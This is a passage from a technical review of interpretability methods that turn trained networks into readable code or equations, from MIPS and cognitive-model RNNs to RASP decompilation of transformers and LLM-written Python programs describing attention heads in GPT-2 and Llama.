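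The other cause is that some networks compute with continuous values instead of discrete ones. MIPS failed on three tasks that require finding the most frequent number so far, and Michaud and colleagues attribute this to the networks' use of continuous values. A program for such a network would need decimal variables. *Weights to Code* (2026), which extracts programs from a specially built transformer, identifies the same limitation in MIPS and avoids it by using a transformer that works directly with continuous values.

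Symbolic distillation can handle continuous values, but as with the normalisers, the choice of coordinates is arbitrary. After distilling their Lorenz network, Tan and colleagues froze the equations and retrained only the linear layers around them. This adjusted the coordinates to suit the equations, whereas MIPS adjusts the coordinates before looking for equations.

### Does the smallest network explain other networks?

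MIPS extracts code from a network that it has trained for the purpose. An existing network with hundreds of hidden values may not use the same method as the smallest network that can do the same task.

A standard result in control theory is that two linear systems with identical behavior and the fewest possible hidden values differ only by a change of coordinates. A linear network that sums the last five numbers using five hidden values must therefore be a chain of five stored numbers, up to a change of coordinates. Anyone who knows the task could work this out without examining the network. A network with more hidden values could work differently, for instance by keeping several overlapping totals or storing the same number twice.

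Michaud and colleagues present MIPS as a way to get a program for a task, and choosing the smallest network is reasonable for that goal. If the goal is instead to explain a given larger network, the smallest network's program is a candidate explanation that still needs testing on the larger one. The normalisers are less of a concern because they can also be applied to a network trained by somebody else, as long as its update function is close to linear.

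### Networks fitted to animal and human choices

Psychologists and neuroscientists have also extracted equations from small recurrent networks. They train a network to predict an animal's or a person's choices, including mistakes, and hope that the network's inner workings suggest how the subject learns.

In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) fitted networks with one to four hidden values to the choices of monkeys, rats and mice. In one task, a monkey repeatedly chose between two options that gave a reward 70% and 30% of the time, and these probabilities swapped without warning. The small networks predicted choices better than over 30 established models and about as well as larger networks.

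To read the networks, Ji-An and colleagues fitted a linear equation to each kind of trial. With two options, it has the form

change in P₁ = β₀ + β₁P₁ + β₂P₂,

where P₁ and P₂ are the current preferences for the two options. Standard models assume that the value of an option fades towards zero when it brings no reward. In the network fitted to a monkey, β₂ was positive after an unrewarded choice of option 1, so the value of the chosen option moved towards that of the other option. Ji-An and colleagues added this rule to a standard model. It then predicted the monkey's choices better than versions with fading towards zero, and nearly as well as the network.

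People usually make too few choices in an experiment to train a separate network for each person. Ji-An and colleagues therefore trained a large "teacher" network on everyone's data, then trained a small "student" network for each person to match the teacher's predicted probabilities. For one mouse, this reduced the number of trials needed to beat the standard models from 3,000 to 350. A similar procedure could produce small networks that approximate large ones that are hard to interpret, although a student learns only its teacher's outputs.

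The training goal also affects which algorithm a network learns. When Ji-An and colleagues trained a network to earn as many rewards as possible, its behaviour resembled Bayesian inference, the mathematically ideal way to update probabilities, and differed from how animals behaved on the same task. *Setting up for failure* (2025) similarly notes that networks trained to perform well rarely reproduce the details of a subject's behaviour beyond general competence.

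SPICE, the method in *Automated Discovery of Sparse and Interpretable Cognitive Equations*, automates more of the interpretation. It fits a recurrent network to choices and then searches for short equations that describe how the network's internal variables change. A precursor, *Computational discovery of human reinforcement learning dynamics from choice behavior*, does this with SINDy, which searches a list of candidate terms for a few that together predict each change. In simulations with a known rule, SPICE recovered the rule's form and constants. On human data, its equations predicted choices better than existing models did, and their structure differed between people with and without depression.

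The network is needed here because choices don't reveal what a person expects. LaFollette, Yuval and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans*, did without one by asking. After each of 100 phones from an imaginary factory, 455 participants stated the probability that the next one would work. SINDy then found the rule

change in Q = 0.11r − 0.24Q²,

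where Q is the stated probability and r is 1 if the phone worked and 0 if it did not. Under this rule, Q stops rising at about 0.68, even if every phone works. The fit was modest, with an R² of 0.20, but better than the 0.14 of the standard linear rule. An equation from a network fitted to choices has a further source of error, since the network's internal variable may not match the person's expectation.

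Researchers can also skip the network and have a language model write the code. Castro Rivadeneira, Stachenfeld and colleagues (2025) found that a simple neural network predicted choices significantly better than programs produced this way. Later programs did better. In *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues, 2026), a language model repeatedly edits Python programs, and those that predict best are most likely to be kept. Across five datasets from humans, monkeys, rats and flies, the best programs predicted choices about as well as recurrent networks did. These programs were long and repetitive, so the language model then simplified them while keeping their accuracy above a set threshold. At the lowest threshold, the programs were simpler than the handmade models, and most still predicted better.

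According to the programs, when people choose among four options, the latest reward replaces the old value of the chosen option, while the values of the other options drift towards the average of recent rewards. If so, a high reward on the last trial should encourage a person to repeat the choice, but high rewards before that should encourage switching, because they raise the value of the alternatives. Kasenberg and colleagues looked for this pattern in the data and found it.

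*Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) compares the two approaches and finds that language models inherit biases from their training data, while equation searches can express only a limited range of rules. Kasenberg and colleagues' programs match the accuracy of recurrent networks, but they are hypotheses about people and animals, not about those networks.

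## How is a trained transformer turned into a readable program?

A transformer runs a fixed number of layers regardless of input length, and each layer processes all positions together, so a program with the same structure is a fixed list of operations on whole sequences. A program for a recurrent network can instead be a loop over a few variables, because the network repeats one update.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, introduced RASP, a programming language built from such operations. There are three main kinds:

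- Select compares positions with one another and returns a grid showing which positions each one draws on.
- Aggregate averages the values at the selected positions. If a position selects two others with the values 10 and 20, it receives 15.
- Elementwise operations compute a new value at each position from values already there.

A program can reverse the string "hey" by selecting, for each position, the position equally far from the other end, then aggregating the letters there. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues explain in *Tracr* (2023) that a select and an aggregate operation together roughly correspond to an attention head, and an elementwise operation to an MLP. The program's sequences of values correspond to the residual stream, the running total of activations at each position to which heads and MLPs add their outputs.

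Three lines are enough to find the most frequent character in a string:

```
a1 = aggregate(all positions so far, token)
logits = project(a1, each letter to itself)
prediction = softmax(logits)
```

At each position, "token" is a list with a 1 for the symbol there and a 0 for every other symbol. Averaging these lists gives each symbol's share of the string. If the string is c, a, b, a, with a start symbol before it and a separator after it, the share of a is 2/6 and every other share is 1/6. The second line turns the letters' shares into scores for the output and discards the shares of the start symbol and separator. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities, and a gets the highest probability.

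### Compiling programs, and reversing the compiler

Lindner and colleagues' Tracr compiles a RASP program into transformer weights. According to *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024), Tracr encodes the comparisons in RASP's select operation as attention matrices, writes functions with finitely many possible inputs as lookup tables, and approximates continuous functions. Researchers know the resulting transformer's algorithm in advance, so it is a good test case for extraction methods.

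A compiler can also produce training data for a decompiler, a second network that receives a transformer's weights and outputs a program. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generate random programs to compile into such data. Their generator starts with the tokens and positions as available inputs. It repeatedly picks a random operation, applies it to suitable inputs, and makes the result available as an input to later operations. Once the program is long enough, the generator removes each input after use, so that all the results eventually feed into one output. Langosco and colleagues also worked on recovering programs from compiled transformers in *Towards Meta-Models for Automated Interpretability* (2024), as did Baker in a 2023 master's thesis.

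A decompiler learns from compiled weights, and trained weights may look very different. Weiss and colleagues compared the attention patterns in their handwritten programs with those of transformers trained on the same tasks. The similarity varied, and for reversing a string the patterns matched only in part. Success on compiled transformers is therefore weak evidence that a decompiler would work on trained ones.

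### Transformers built to be readable

Researchers can avoid this problem by training a transformer that already has the form of a program. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, the residual stream is a set of separate named variables, each attention head reads a few of them and copies or counts values, and each MLP is a lookup table. Early in training, a head may read a weighted mixture of several variables. A "temperature" setting then falls gradually until each head reads definite variables, and software can convert the trained model to Python.

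Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, measured how much these constraints reduce performance. They trained 2,160 such networks on nine tasks. The best ones sorted short lists and counted symbols perfectly on the test samples. On adding numbers of one or two digits, the best network got 75% of the output symbols right but only 2.7% of the complete answers. A larger network, trained on different data and for a different length of time, later got 76% of the complete answers right.

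Much of the loss in accuracy occurs when soft choices become definite. At one point in training, an addition network got 90.5% of answers right with soft choices, but the program extracted from it got only 14.2% right. With further training the network adapted to definite choices, but it ended at 56.1%. *Learning Transformer Programs* also identifies optimisation as the main difficulty, because for many tasks people can write a perfect program of this kind but training fails to find one.

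Reading the code can still be worthwhile, because it can reveal errors that tests miss. Lee and colleagues examined a program that labels each symbol in a list with the number of times it occurs. The program was correct on every test sample, but given seven 4s it returned a count of six. The code showed that the program counted seven correctly but had no label "7" to output, because no training example had needed one. After they added examples with larger counts and retrained five networks, all five were correct on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven symbols.

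A longer program may be readable only line by line. The programs that rank symbols by frequency have over 2,000 lines. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the right answer is 4, 3, 1, but one program returned 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the error to a line that correctly counts four 4s. The program multiplies this count by learned weights, which lowers the score for putting 3 in second place by 8.6 and the score for putting 4 there by only 1.4. This explains one mistake, but they could not recover the whole ranking algorithm.

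The Discrete Transformer, from *Weights to Code*, uses single numbers as its variables. Each attention head copies a number from one position, and small MLPs combine two numbers at a time. To extract a program, the software tests whether a head always copies from a fixed distance back, or always copies the largest or smallest recent number. It then uses PySR to find an equation for each MLP. For a task that outputs 1 when exactly one of the last two bits is 1, the extracted code simplifies to

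yₜ = xₜ + xₜ₋₁ − 2xₜxₜ₋₁,

which is exactly right for bits.

The extracted programs were perfect on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks, compared with 21 for MIPS, and also handled five tasks with continuous quantities. But the benchmark left out tasks whose rules PySR's usual operators can't express. The architecture also limits what a network of a given depth can do, because combining information from many positions may take more layers as the input grows.

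These constraints also affect which algorithm the network learns. To find the larger of two numbers, the Discrete Transformer normally computes xₜ₋₁ + max(0, xₜ − xₜ₋₁). With its MLPs removed, it learned an attention head that copies the larger number. Each program correctly describes the network it came from, but neither explains how an ordinary transformer does the task.

### Decompiling an ordinary transformer

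In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) start with small GPT-2-style transformers trained in the usual way. They first rewrite the whole network as a program, without trying to make it readable, and then simplify the program. It is written in D-RASP, their dialect of RASP, which uses the same softmax averaging as a real attention head.

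The rewriting relies on the fact that activations in the residual stream are sums. At the input, the activations at position i are

hᵢ = E·tokenᵢ + P·posᵢ,

where E has one column of activations for each symbol and P has one for each position. An attention head scores how strongly position i should draw on position j by computing hᵢᵀQᵀKhⱼ, where Q and K are matrices of weights. Multiplying this out gives four terms, one of which is

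tokenᵢᵀ (EᵀQᵀKE) tokenⱼ.

The matrix in brackets is a table with a row and a column for every symbol, and each entry gives how strongly one symbol attends to another. The table is the same size whether the network uses 16 or 256 activations per position, and people can read it because its rows and columns stand for symbols. The other three terms relate symbols to positions, positions to symbols, and positions to positions.

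Each term becomes a select line in the program. The head's output splits in the same way into one variable that averages tokens and another that averages positions. Later layers produce new variables from every existing one, so most variables stand for one path through the network, such as "tokens, averaged by head 2 in layer 1, then averaged again by head 1 in layer 2". A network with one layer and one head becomes a 13-line program.

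Layer normalisation makes this splitting difficult. Before each head and MLP, it subtracts the average of the activations and divides them by their standard deviation. Because that divisor depends on all the activations at once, normalising a sum gives a different result from normalising each part and adding the results. Huang and colleagues therefore replace the divisor with a constant. They assume that this barely changes the network's behaviour, which they call the linear layer norm assumption. They prove that if the replacement doesn't change the behaviour, the D-RASP program gives exactly the same outputs as the transformer.

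The exact program is usually enormous. With four heads per layer, each head makes a new variable from every existing one, which multiplies the number of variables by five, and giving each variable its own MLP doubles it again. The number grows tenfold with every layer, from 2 to 20,000 after four layers. Select lines compare pairs of variables, so their number grows even faster. For the task of finding the most frequent character, a one-layer network gave 56 lines and a four-layer network gave 16,201,616.

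Huang and colleagues shorten the program in two steps:

1. Causal pruning removes connections that the output doesn't need. Each connection has an adjustable gate, and when the gate closes, a learned constant replaces the information that flowed through it. Training adjusts the gates to keep the outputs close to the original while leaving as few connections open as possible. The procedure prunes whole heads and MLPs before it splits the survivors into paths, so it never has to write out millions of lines.
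2. The software then tries to replace the remaining tables and MLPs with entries from a library of simple primitives, such as "the two symbols are equal" or "one position earlier". It accepts a replacement only if the program still behaves enough like the network. If no primitive fits a table, it pushes the entries towards zero and whole numbers to make them easier to read.

The 56-line program and the one with 16 million lines both shrank to the three lines shown above.

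A decompilation succeeds if, on at least 90% of inputs, the program makes the same prediction as the network at every position scored during training. This is stricter than checking single symbols. But pruning also fits new constants and sometimes new MLPs to the network's outputs, so the final program is partly a fitted surrogate. Its variables are still tied to locations in the network, so researchers could test them with interchange interventions.

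Automation also gives only a partial explanation. In the published programs, library primitives replaced 34% of the select operations, 30% of the project operations and 19% of the MLPs. A person has to interpret the rest from tables or from examples of inputs and outputs.

### A program for copying

One network learned to copy a list of numbers in which no number occurs twice. In slightly simplified notation, the extracted program is:

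```
s1 = select(key=pos, query=pos, key is one place before query)
a1 = aggregate(s1, token)
s2 = select(key=a1, query=token, key equals query)
a2 = aggregate(s2, token)
logits = project(a2, each symbol to itself)
prediction = softmax(logits + bias)
```

The query is the position that collects information, and the keys are the positions it may collect from. Suppose that the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and that the network has already copied the first two numbers. The first two lines of the program record the previous symbol at every position:

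| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | separator | 14 | 23 |
| Previous symbol (a1) | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | separator | 14 |

The current symbol, at position 7, is 23. The third line finds position 3, where the previous symbol is also 23. The fourth line retrieves the symbol at position 3, which is 6, the next number to copy. Special rules make the program output the first number of the list after the separator. When there is nothing left to copy, the bias favours the symbol that ends the output.

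This is an induction head, a mechanism that researchers had already found in language models and proposed for this task. The decompiler recovered it without being given that hypothesis, although its library contains the two comparisons the program needs. The program also shows why repeated numbers cause trouble. If 23 occurred twice in the list, two positions would match, and the fourth line would average the symbols there.

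Another group of networks learned to copy lists in which symbols may repeat but no pair of neighbouring symbols appears twice. Partway through training, one network's program matched the current symbol and the one before it separately, then added the two results. By the end, it used an MLP to combine three neighbouring symbols into one variable. Both versions copied well, so a network's algorithm can change while its behaviour stays almost the same.

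A program for nested brackets does something cleverer. The rule is that brackets must balance and may be at most four deep. Aggregation gives only the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start symbol, and shares alone don't reveal how many brackets are open. But the start symbol occurs exactly once, so its share serves as a unit of measurement. The program allows another opening bracket only if

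share of "(" − share of ")" < 4 × share of the start symbol.

### Short programs and long inputs

Interest in extracting RASP programs comes partly from a puzzle about length generalisation, a network's ability to handle inputs longer than those it trained on. Transformers can do this on some tasks but not on others that look just as simple. To explain the difference, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) conjectured in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* that transformers tend to generalise to longer inputs on tasks that have a short program in RASP-L, a dialect of RASP that restricts how programs can use positions.

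Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, made this precise with a dialect called C-RASP. Its programs count the positions that meet a condition, then add, subtract and compare the counts. For example, to check whether a string contains "ab", a program marks every b that directly follows an a, counts the marks, and accepts if there is at least one. They proved that if such a program exists for a task, an idealised learner will generalise to longer inputs once its training inputs are long enough. Real training only approximates this learner, which fits its training inputs perfectly and favours simple transformers. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) shows that no general method can compute how long the training inputs must be.

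The theory still predicts experimental results well. Huang, Yang and colleagues found C-RASP programs for 13 of 17 regular languages and proved that none exists for the other four. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols generalised to strings of 101 to 150 symbols on the 13 languages but failed to do so on the other four. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports the same division with training lengths up to 200 and test lengths up to 500.

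These results concern which tasks have short programs, not whether a network that generalises runs one. Decompiling the network is a way to find out. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues trained networks on inputs of length up to 50, tested them on lengths from 51 to 150, and required the extracted programs to match the networks on lengths up to 150.

| | Tasks | Best network generalised | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalise | Of these, decompiled |
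|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 11 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 17 | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

This is good evidence that small transformers that generalise often run short programs. The programs are also fairly stable. For 17 of 21 networks, every pruning run that reached 90% agreement gave either the published set of connections or a larger or smaller version of it. Huang and colleagues also trained ten networks to find the most frequent character and extracted the same program from all ten, although the pruned networks had seven different layouts.

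Some of the successes are less impressive than others. For three of the nine formal languages, the extracted program uses no attention. One of these is the language of strings that contain only 1s. Another 1 or the end of the string is always allowed, so the program gives the same output for every input.

### Does a failed decompilation mean there is no program?

Huang and colleagues argue that a network that doesn't generalise probably uses heuristics that no short program describes, so failing to decompile it is a finding about the network. The network may instead run a short program that their method missed.

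Theory supports their reading for the three algorithmic tasks on which every network failed to generalise: copying strings with repeated symbols, parity and binary addition. Huang, Yang and colleagues proved that no program in their extended version of C-RASP computes parity, and that their idealised transformers can't copy arbitrary strings or add numbers of unlimited length. So no short program of this type can solve these tasks at every length, but one could still describe a network's imperfect behaviour. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues also tried pruning the networks they hadn't decompiled, leaving layer normalisation intact. Most still needed many of their connections, so layer normalisation was not the only obstacle.

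But on five formal languages, decompilation failed even though the networks generalised, in every case because a constant could not replace the divisor in layer normalisation. One of the five contains the strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0. This language has no C-RASP program, so there may be no short program to find. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (Jobanputra, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) uses the lack of a C-RASP program to explain why transformers make persistent errors on a closely related task. The network's perfect score on this language up to length 150 may mean only that the test contained few hard cases.

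Another of the five languages consists of brackets nested at most three deep. Huang and colleagues decompiled the networks for depths of two, four and twelve, and changing the 4 to a 3 in the program for depth four makes it correct for depth three. The network for depth three may have learned something more complicated, but it seems at least as likely that the method missed a program like this one. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss a program when layer normalisation interferes, though they consider this uncommon. Among the formal languages, it may have happened to as many as five of the 14 networks that generalised.

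When the same network is trained from different random weights, some runs also generalise but cannot be decompiled, while others can be decompiled but do not generalise. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks on each of the eight algorithmic tasks. Of these 80 networks, 56 generalised and 56 could be decompiled, but the two sets only partly overlapped. On the task of copying lists with unique pairs, all ten generalised and seven could be decompiled. On a task that interleaves three strings and asks for the majority bit in each, none generalised and two could be decompiled.

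Whether decompilation succeeds also depends on the input lengths the program must match. Six networks were almost perfect on inputs of up to 50 symbols but mostly failed on long ones. When Huang and colleagues required programs to match these networks only up to length 50, decompilation worked for three of them. It had originally failed for those three because it included long inputs, on which the networks behave erratically. For the other three, the method found no short program even on lengths that the networks handled well.

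More evidence could distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers could build transformers around known programs, include layer normalisation that resists the linear replacement, and count how often decompilation fails to recover the program. They could also train more networks on brackets of depth three to see whether the failure recurs.

A more direct test would start with the three-deep version of the bracket program and use distributed alignment search to look for its variables in the original network, with layer normalisation unchanged. If interchange interventions on new pairs of strings gave the outputs expected from the program, the decompiler would have missed a program. If they did not, that program would be an unlikely explanation, but others could still fit. The claim that a network has no short program becomes more credible as searches with other primitives also fail,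 provided that those searches reliably find programs in networks known to contain them.

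## Can generated code stand in for parts of a language model?

Researchers have decompiled whole transformers when the networks were small and trained for a single task. Language models are much larger and learn from many kinds of text, so researchers usually try to explain them one component at a time. They can then test each explanation by putting it in the component's place, as Tan and colleagues did with equations for MLP layers.

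### Logical formulas for neurons

An early search of this kind, *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020), looked for formulas that describe single neurons in a network that recognises scenes in photographs. Mu and Andreas marked the image positions where a neuron's activation was in its top 0.5%, and compared these with positions that people had labelled with concepts such as "water" or "blue". They scored each match by intersection over union (IoU), the number of positions in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If a neuron has 100 marked positions, a concept covers 200, and 60 are in both sets, the IoU is 60/240, or 0.25.

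Combining 1,105 concepts with AND, OR and NOT produces too many long formulas to try them all. Mu and Andreas therefore used beam search, which keeps the ten best formulas at each length and extends only those. The average IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. For one neuron, the best single concept was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The longest formula added tennis courts, baseball fields and several other sports grounds, excluded football fields, and reached 0.17.

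Beam search can miss the best formula, which may extend a shorter one that was not in the top ten. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed a search that always finds the best formula under the usual restrictions, in about the same time. They found that when concepts overlapped, 10–40% of the formulas from beam search were not the best available. The guarantee requires a fixed list of concepts, which may not include the right one. One neuron studied by Mu and Andreas seemed to detect vertical rails, which nobody had labelled, so their search returned "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape".

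### Language models as proposers

A language model can propose any rule that code can express, so researchers don't need a fixed list of candidates. But they can't search all possible Python programs, so they can't guarantee that no better rule exists. The proposals don't have to be reliable as long as a fixed procedure runs and scores each one. *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (2023) found that language models are very good at proposing rules from a few examples, and that they get strong results when a separate interpreter filters those rules.

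Plausible explanations can be wrong if they aren't filtered. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4's plain-English descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates, and interventions gave little or no evidence that the neurons played the causal role described.

Language models also seem to be better at proposing explanations than at testing them. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* gave language models 84 small transformers whose components have known roles. The stronger models usually based their hypotheses on what they had observed. More of the failures came later, from incomplete tests, code that crashed, or hypotheses left unresolved. Nearly half of the code runs by GPT-5.4, one of the models tested, ended in an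 error.

A fixed score also makes it less important where an idea came from. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.1 explain components that other researchers had already studied, and found signs that it had memorised the published answer for at least one of six tasks. A memorised explanation looks like a discovery when it is scored on agreement with the published answer, but scoring every explanation on how well it matches the component's behaviour holds memorised and new ones to the same test.

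### From attention patterns to Python

Hayes and colleagues applied this approach to every attention head in four language models: BERT-base, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3.2-3B. For each sentence, an attention head produces a matrix with a row and a column for every token. A row gives the shares of attention that one token pays to the others, and these shares add up to 1. The procedure had five steps:

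1. The researchers ran each model on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories, and recorded the matrices.
2. For each head, they wrote a prompt of about 4,000 tokens that listed pairs of tokens and the attention between them.
3. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, wrote Python functions that take a sentence and return a matrix. The functions could call software that analyses grammar.
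4. A fixed procedure ran the functions and measured how far their matrices were from the real ones. Functions that didn't run got the worst possible score.
5. Claude saw where the best function had done well and badly, and revised it once. The researchers kept whichever version did better on new sentences.

People still supplied some of the hypotheses, because the prompt listed patterns to look for: attention to the first token, to the previous token, to the token itself, and along grammatical relations. The prompt also named the model and the head, which could have helped Claude recall published findings about GPT-2. Generating the library of 1,664 programs, one per head, took fewer than 4,000 candidates and cost about $150, or nine cents per head.

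To compare a finished program with a head, Hayes and colleagues used a version of IoU for weights. It adds up the smaller of the two weights in every cell of the matrices and divides by the sum of the larger ones. In this invented example, the program sends all attention to the first token:

| Attention from | Head: to "The" | to "dog" | to "barked" | Program: to "The" | to "dog" | to "barked" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
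| The | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| barked | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The smaller weights add up to 1 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.5, and the larger ones to 1 + 1.2 + 1.3 = 3.5. The IoU is 2.5/3.5, or about 71%, although the program misses all the attention the head gives to "dog" and "barked".

Each head then received the program with the highest IoU in its model's library, even if it was written for a different head. The average IoU was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama, well above baselines that spread attention evenly or choose tokens at random. An appendix gives lower averages of 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama.

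The programs fit BERT much worse, and most of its heads had low scores. Hayes and colleagues suggest that training BERT to fill in missing words using the text on both sides produces more complex patterns. Each token in BERT can also attend to more tokens. In a ten-token sentence, it can attend to all ten, while a token in GPT-2 can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, 5.5 on average.

### Replacing the heads

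Hayes and colleagues first replaced the heads with the highest IoU. Besides measuring perplexity, they gave the altered models six multiple-choice tests of science and common sense, with 200 questions each. Accuracy did not fall significantly until they had replaced more than 30–40% of the heads. But with 200 questions, chance can easily move a score by three or four percentage points, so these tests could miss small losses.

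As a control, they replaced heads with random programs from the wrong category, such as a grammatical program for a head that attends to the first token. With a quarter of its heads replaced, Llama scored 48% and 52% on the two tests with two options per question, and between 26% and 37% on the others, which is close to guessing. It scored this low even though the categories overlap, so some of the "wrong" programs may have resembled the right ones.

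The control shows that a head's pattern can't be arbitrary. It doesn't show that the network needs the right pattern, because a bad program can do more harm than removing the head. If a head normally adds almost nothing to the residual stream, a program that makes it copy the previous word adds information that later layers were never trained to handle. Deleting the head adds no such information, so deletion is a more informative comparison.

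### Heads that attend to the first token

Each row of attention has to add up to 1, so a head can't attend to nothing. Many heads instead put much of their attention on the first token, whatever it is. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that 77% of the heads in GPT2-XL and 99% of those in LLaMA3-8B give the first token more than 30% of their attention on average. The vector that a head copies from the first token tends to be small, so this attention adds little to the residual stream. When Gu and colleagues trained models whose attention did not have to add up to 1, this pattern did not develop.

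If the vector copied from "The" in the example is zero, the program with an IoU of 71% has exactly the same effect as deleting the head. A program can therefore score well and replace a head harmlessly even if it has missed everything the head does. This may also help explain why Hayes and colleagues found a rank correlation above 0.9 between a higher IoU and a smaller rise in perplexity, since heads that attend to the first token are easy to imitate and can often be changed without much harm. Comparing several programs for the same head would show whether a better match leads to a smaller rise in perplexity.

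Networks can work without many of their attention heads. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) found that only 8 of the 96 heads in one translation network made a significant difference when removed individually, and removing four of those eight improved the translations. Hayes and colleagues suggest that a similar effect may explain why some models answered more questions correctly after the first replacements.

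Removable heads probably don't account for all of the success, though. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.2-3B, one of the models that Hayes and colleagues studied. For each input, they chose which heads to switch off by how much each head attended to the first token. They could switch off about 8% of the heads this way and stay within 1% of the model's normal accuracy on a large multiple-choice exam. Across 14 models, the average was less than 5% with this measure and 12% with the best measure for each model, which was usually the size of a head's output. The two studies use different standards of success, but 8% is far below 30–40%. A head that attends mostly to the first token may also still do something important with the rest of its attention.

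A stricter control than deletion would give each head a fixed attention pattern, regardless of the words in the input. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, replaced attention matrices with their averages over many inputs. Replacing half of the matrices reduced the models' performance little or not at all. A program that outperforms such an average must have captured something about how the head responds to particular sentences, but Hayes and colleagues don't report this comparison.

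The score could also leave out the first token. Haklay and colleagues do this before analysing a head, and rescale the remaining weights to add up to 1. Under that rule, the program in the example would score zero.

A head that attends only to the first token in simple stories may have a different function on other text. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024), for example, describes a head in Llama 2-7B that is mostly inactive on computer code but more active on Wikipedia articles.

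### Programs written for other heads

For 138 of GPT-2's 144 heads (95.8%), the best program in the library was one Claude had written for a different head. Programs averaged an IoU of 46% on the heads they were written for, while the best program for each head averaged 61%. In TinyLlama, the best program had been written for another head in 703 of 704 cases, and the average IoU rose from 28% to 67%.

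Hayes and colleagues take this as a sign that some programs are general enough to describe many heads. That is plausible, but an average of 28% also means that Claude usually failed to describe the TinyLlama head it had been shown. Much of the fit came from choosing among hundreds of programs by a fixed score. The libraries for TinyLlama and Llama were almost five times as large as GPT-2's, which gave each of their heads more chances of a good match and may partly explain the finding that larger models are easier to describe. Library size can't explain why Llama scored higher than TinyLlama, because TinyLlama's library was slightly larger.

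Because each head's program is chosen from a shared library, its code may also include rules that don't describe the head. In Llama, a few programs were chosen repeatedly, and many of these send most attention to the first token but occasionally follow another rule. A program that attends to the preceding verb in some sentences and to the first token otherwise could be chosen for a head that has nothing to do with verbs, just because both usually attend to the first token. Deleting the verb rule and scoring the program again would show whether the rule contributes to the score.

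Haklay and colleagues propose another causal test, which checks whether components that supposedly have the same function are interchangeable. If two heads have the same best program, swapping their attention patterns should do little damage, and less than swapping the patterns of heads with different programs.

### Text and activations

Hayes and colleagues conclude that their method can almost completely capture the functional role of up to 30–40% of attention heads. This claim is too strong, because a head determines both where attention goes and what information to copy from there. The programs replace only the attention pattern, while the network's own weights still do the copying.

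The programs also work from the text, whereas a head works from activations, which by the middle of a network may contain information that earlier heads have brought from other words. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in Claude Haiku 3.5, involving a head that tends to link places that don't belong together. In a text about a trip to Zambia, this head attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

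A program could in principle reproduce this pattern, since the text determines all the activations. But it would have to recognise the charity's name and identify where the earlier head had put the information. A short program is more likely to treat the attention to "a" as noise.

Even when a pattern is visible in the text, the obvious rule may be slightly wrong. Luger and colleagues found a head that joins the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The examples suggested that it does this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When they tried all the years in one sentence, the head joined the tokens strongly only up to 1986.

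Other methods start from the head's actual input. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) first uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned directions called features. It then calculates from the head's weights which pairs of features cause the head to attend, and what the head passes on when they do. One rule for GPT-2 small is that "If" followed later by "then" activates a particular output feature. Other rules describe what suppresses a feature, which a list of examples that activate it would not show.

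About 100 "If … then" rules described most features well, but they generally fit worse in later layers. The Python programs fit GPT-2's later layers better than its early ones. The two scores measure different things, so both results can be true if later heads often have simple attention patterns but pass on information that is hard to describe.

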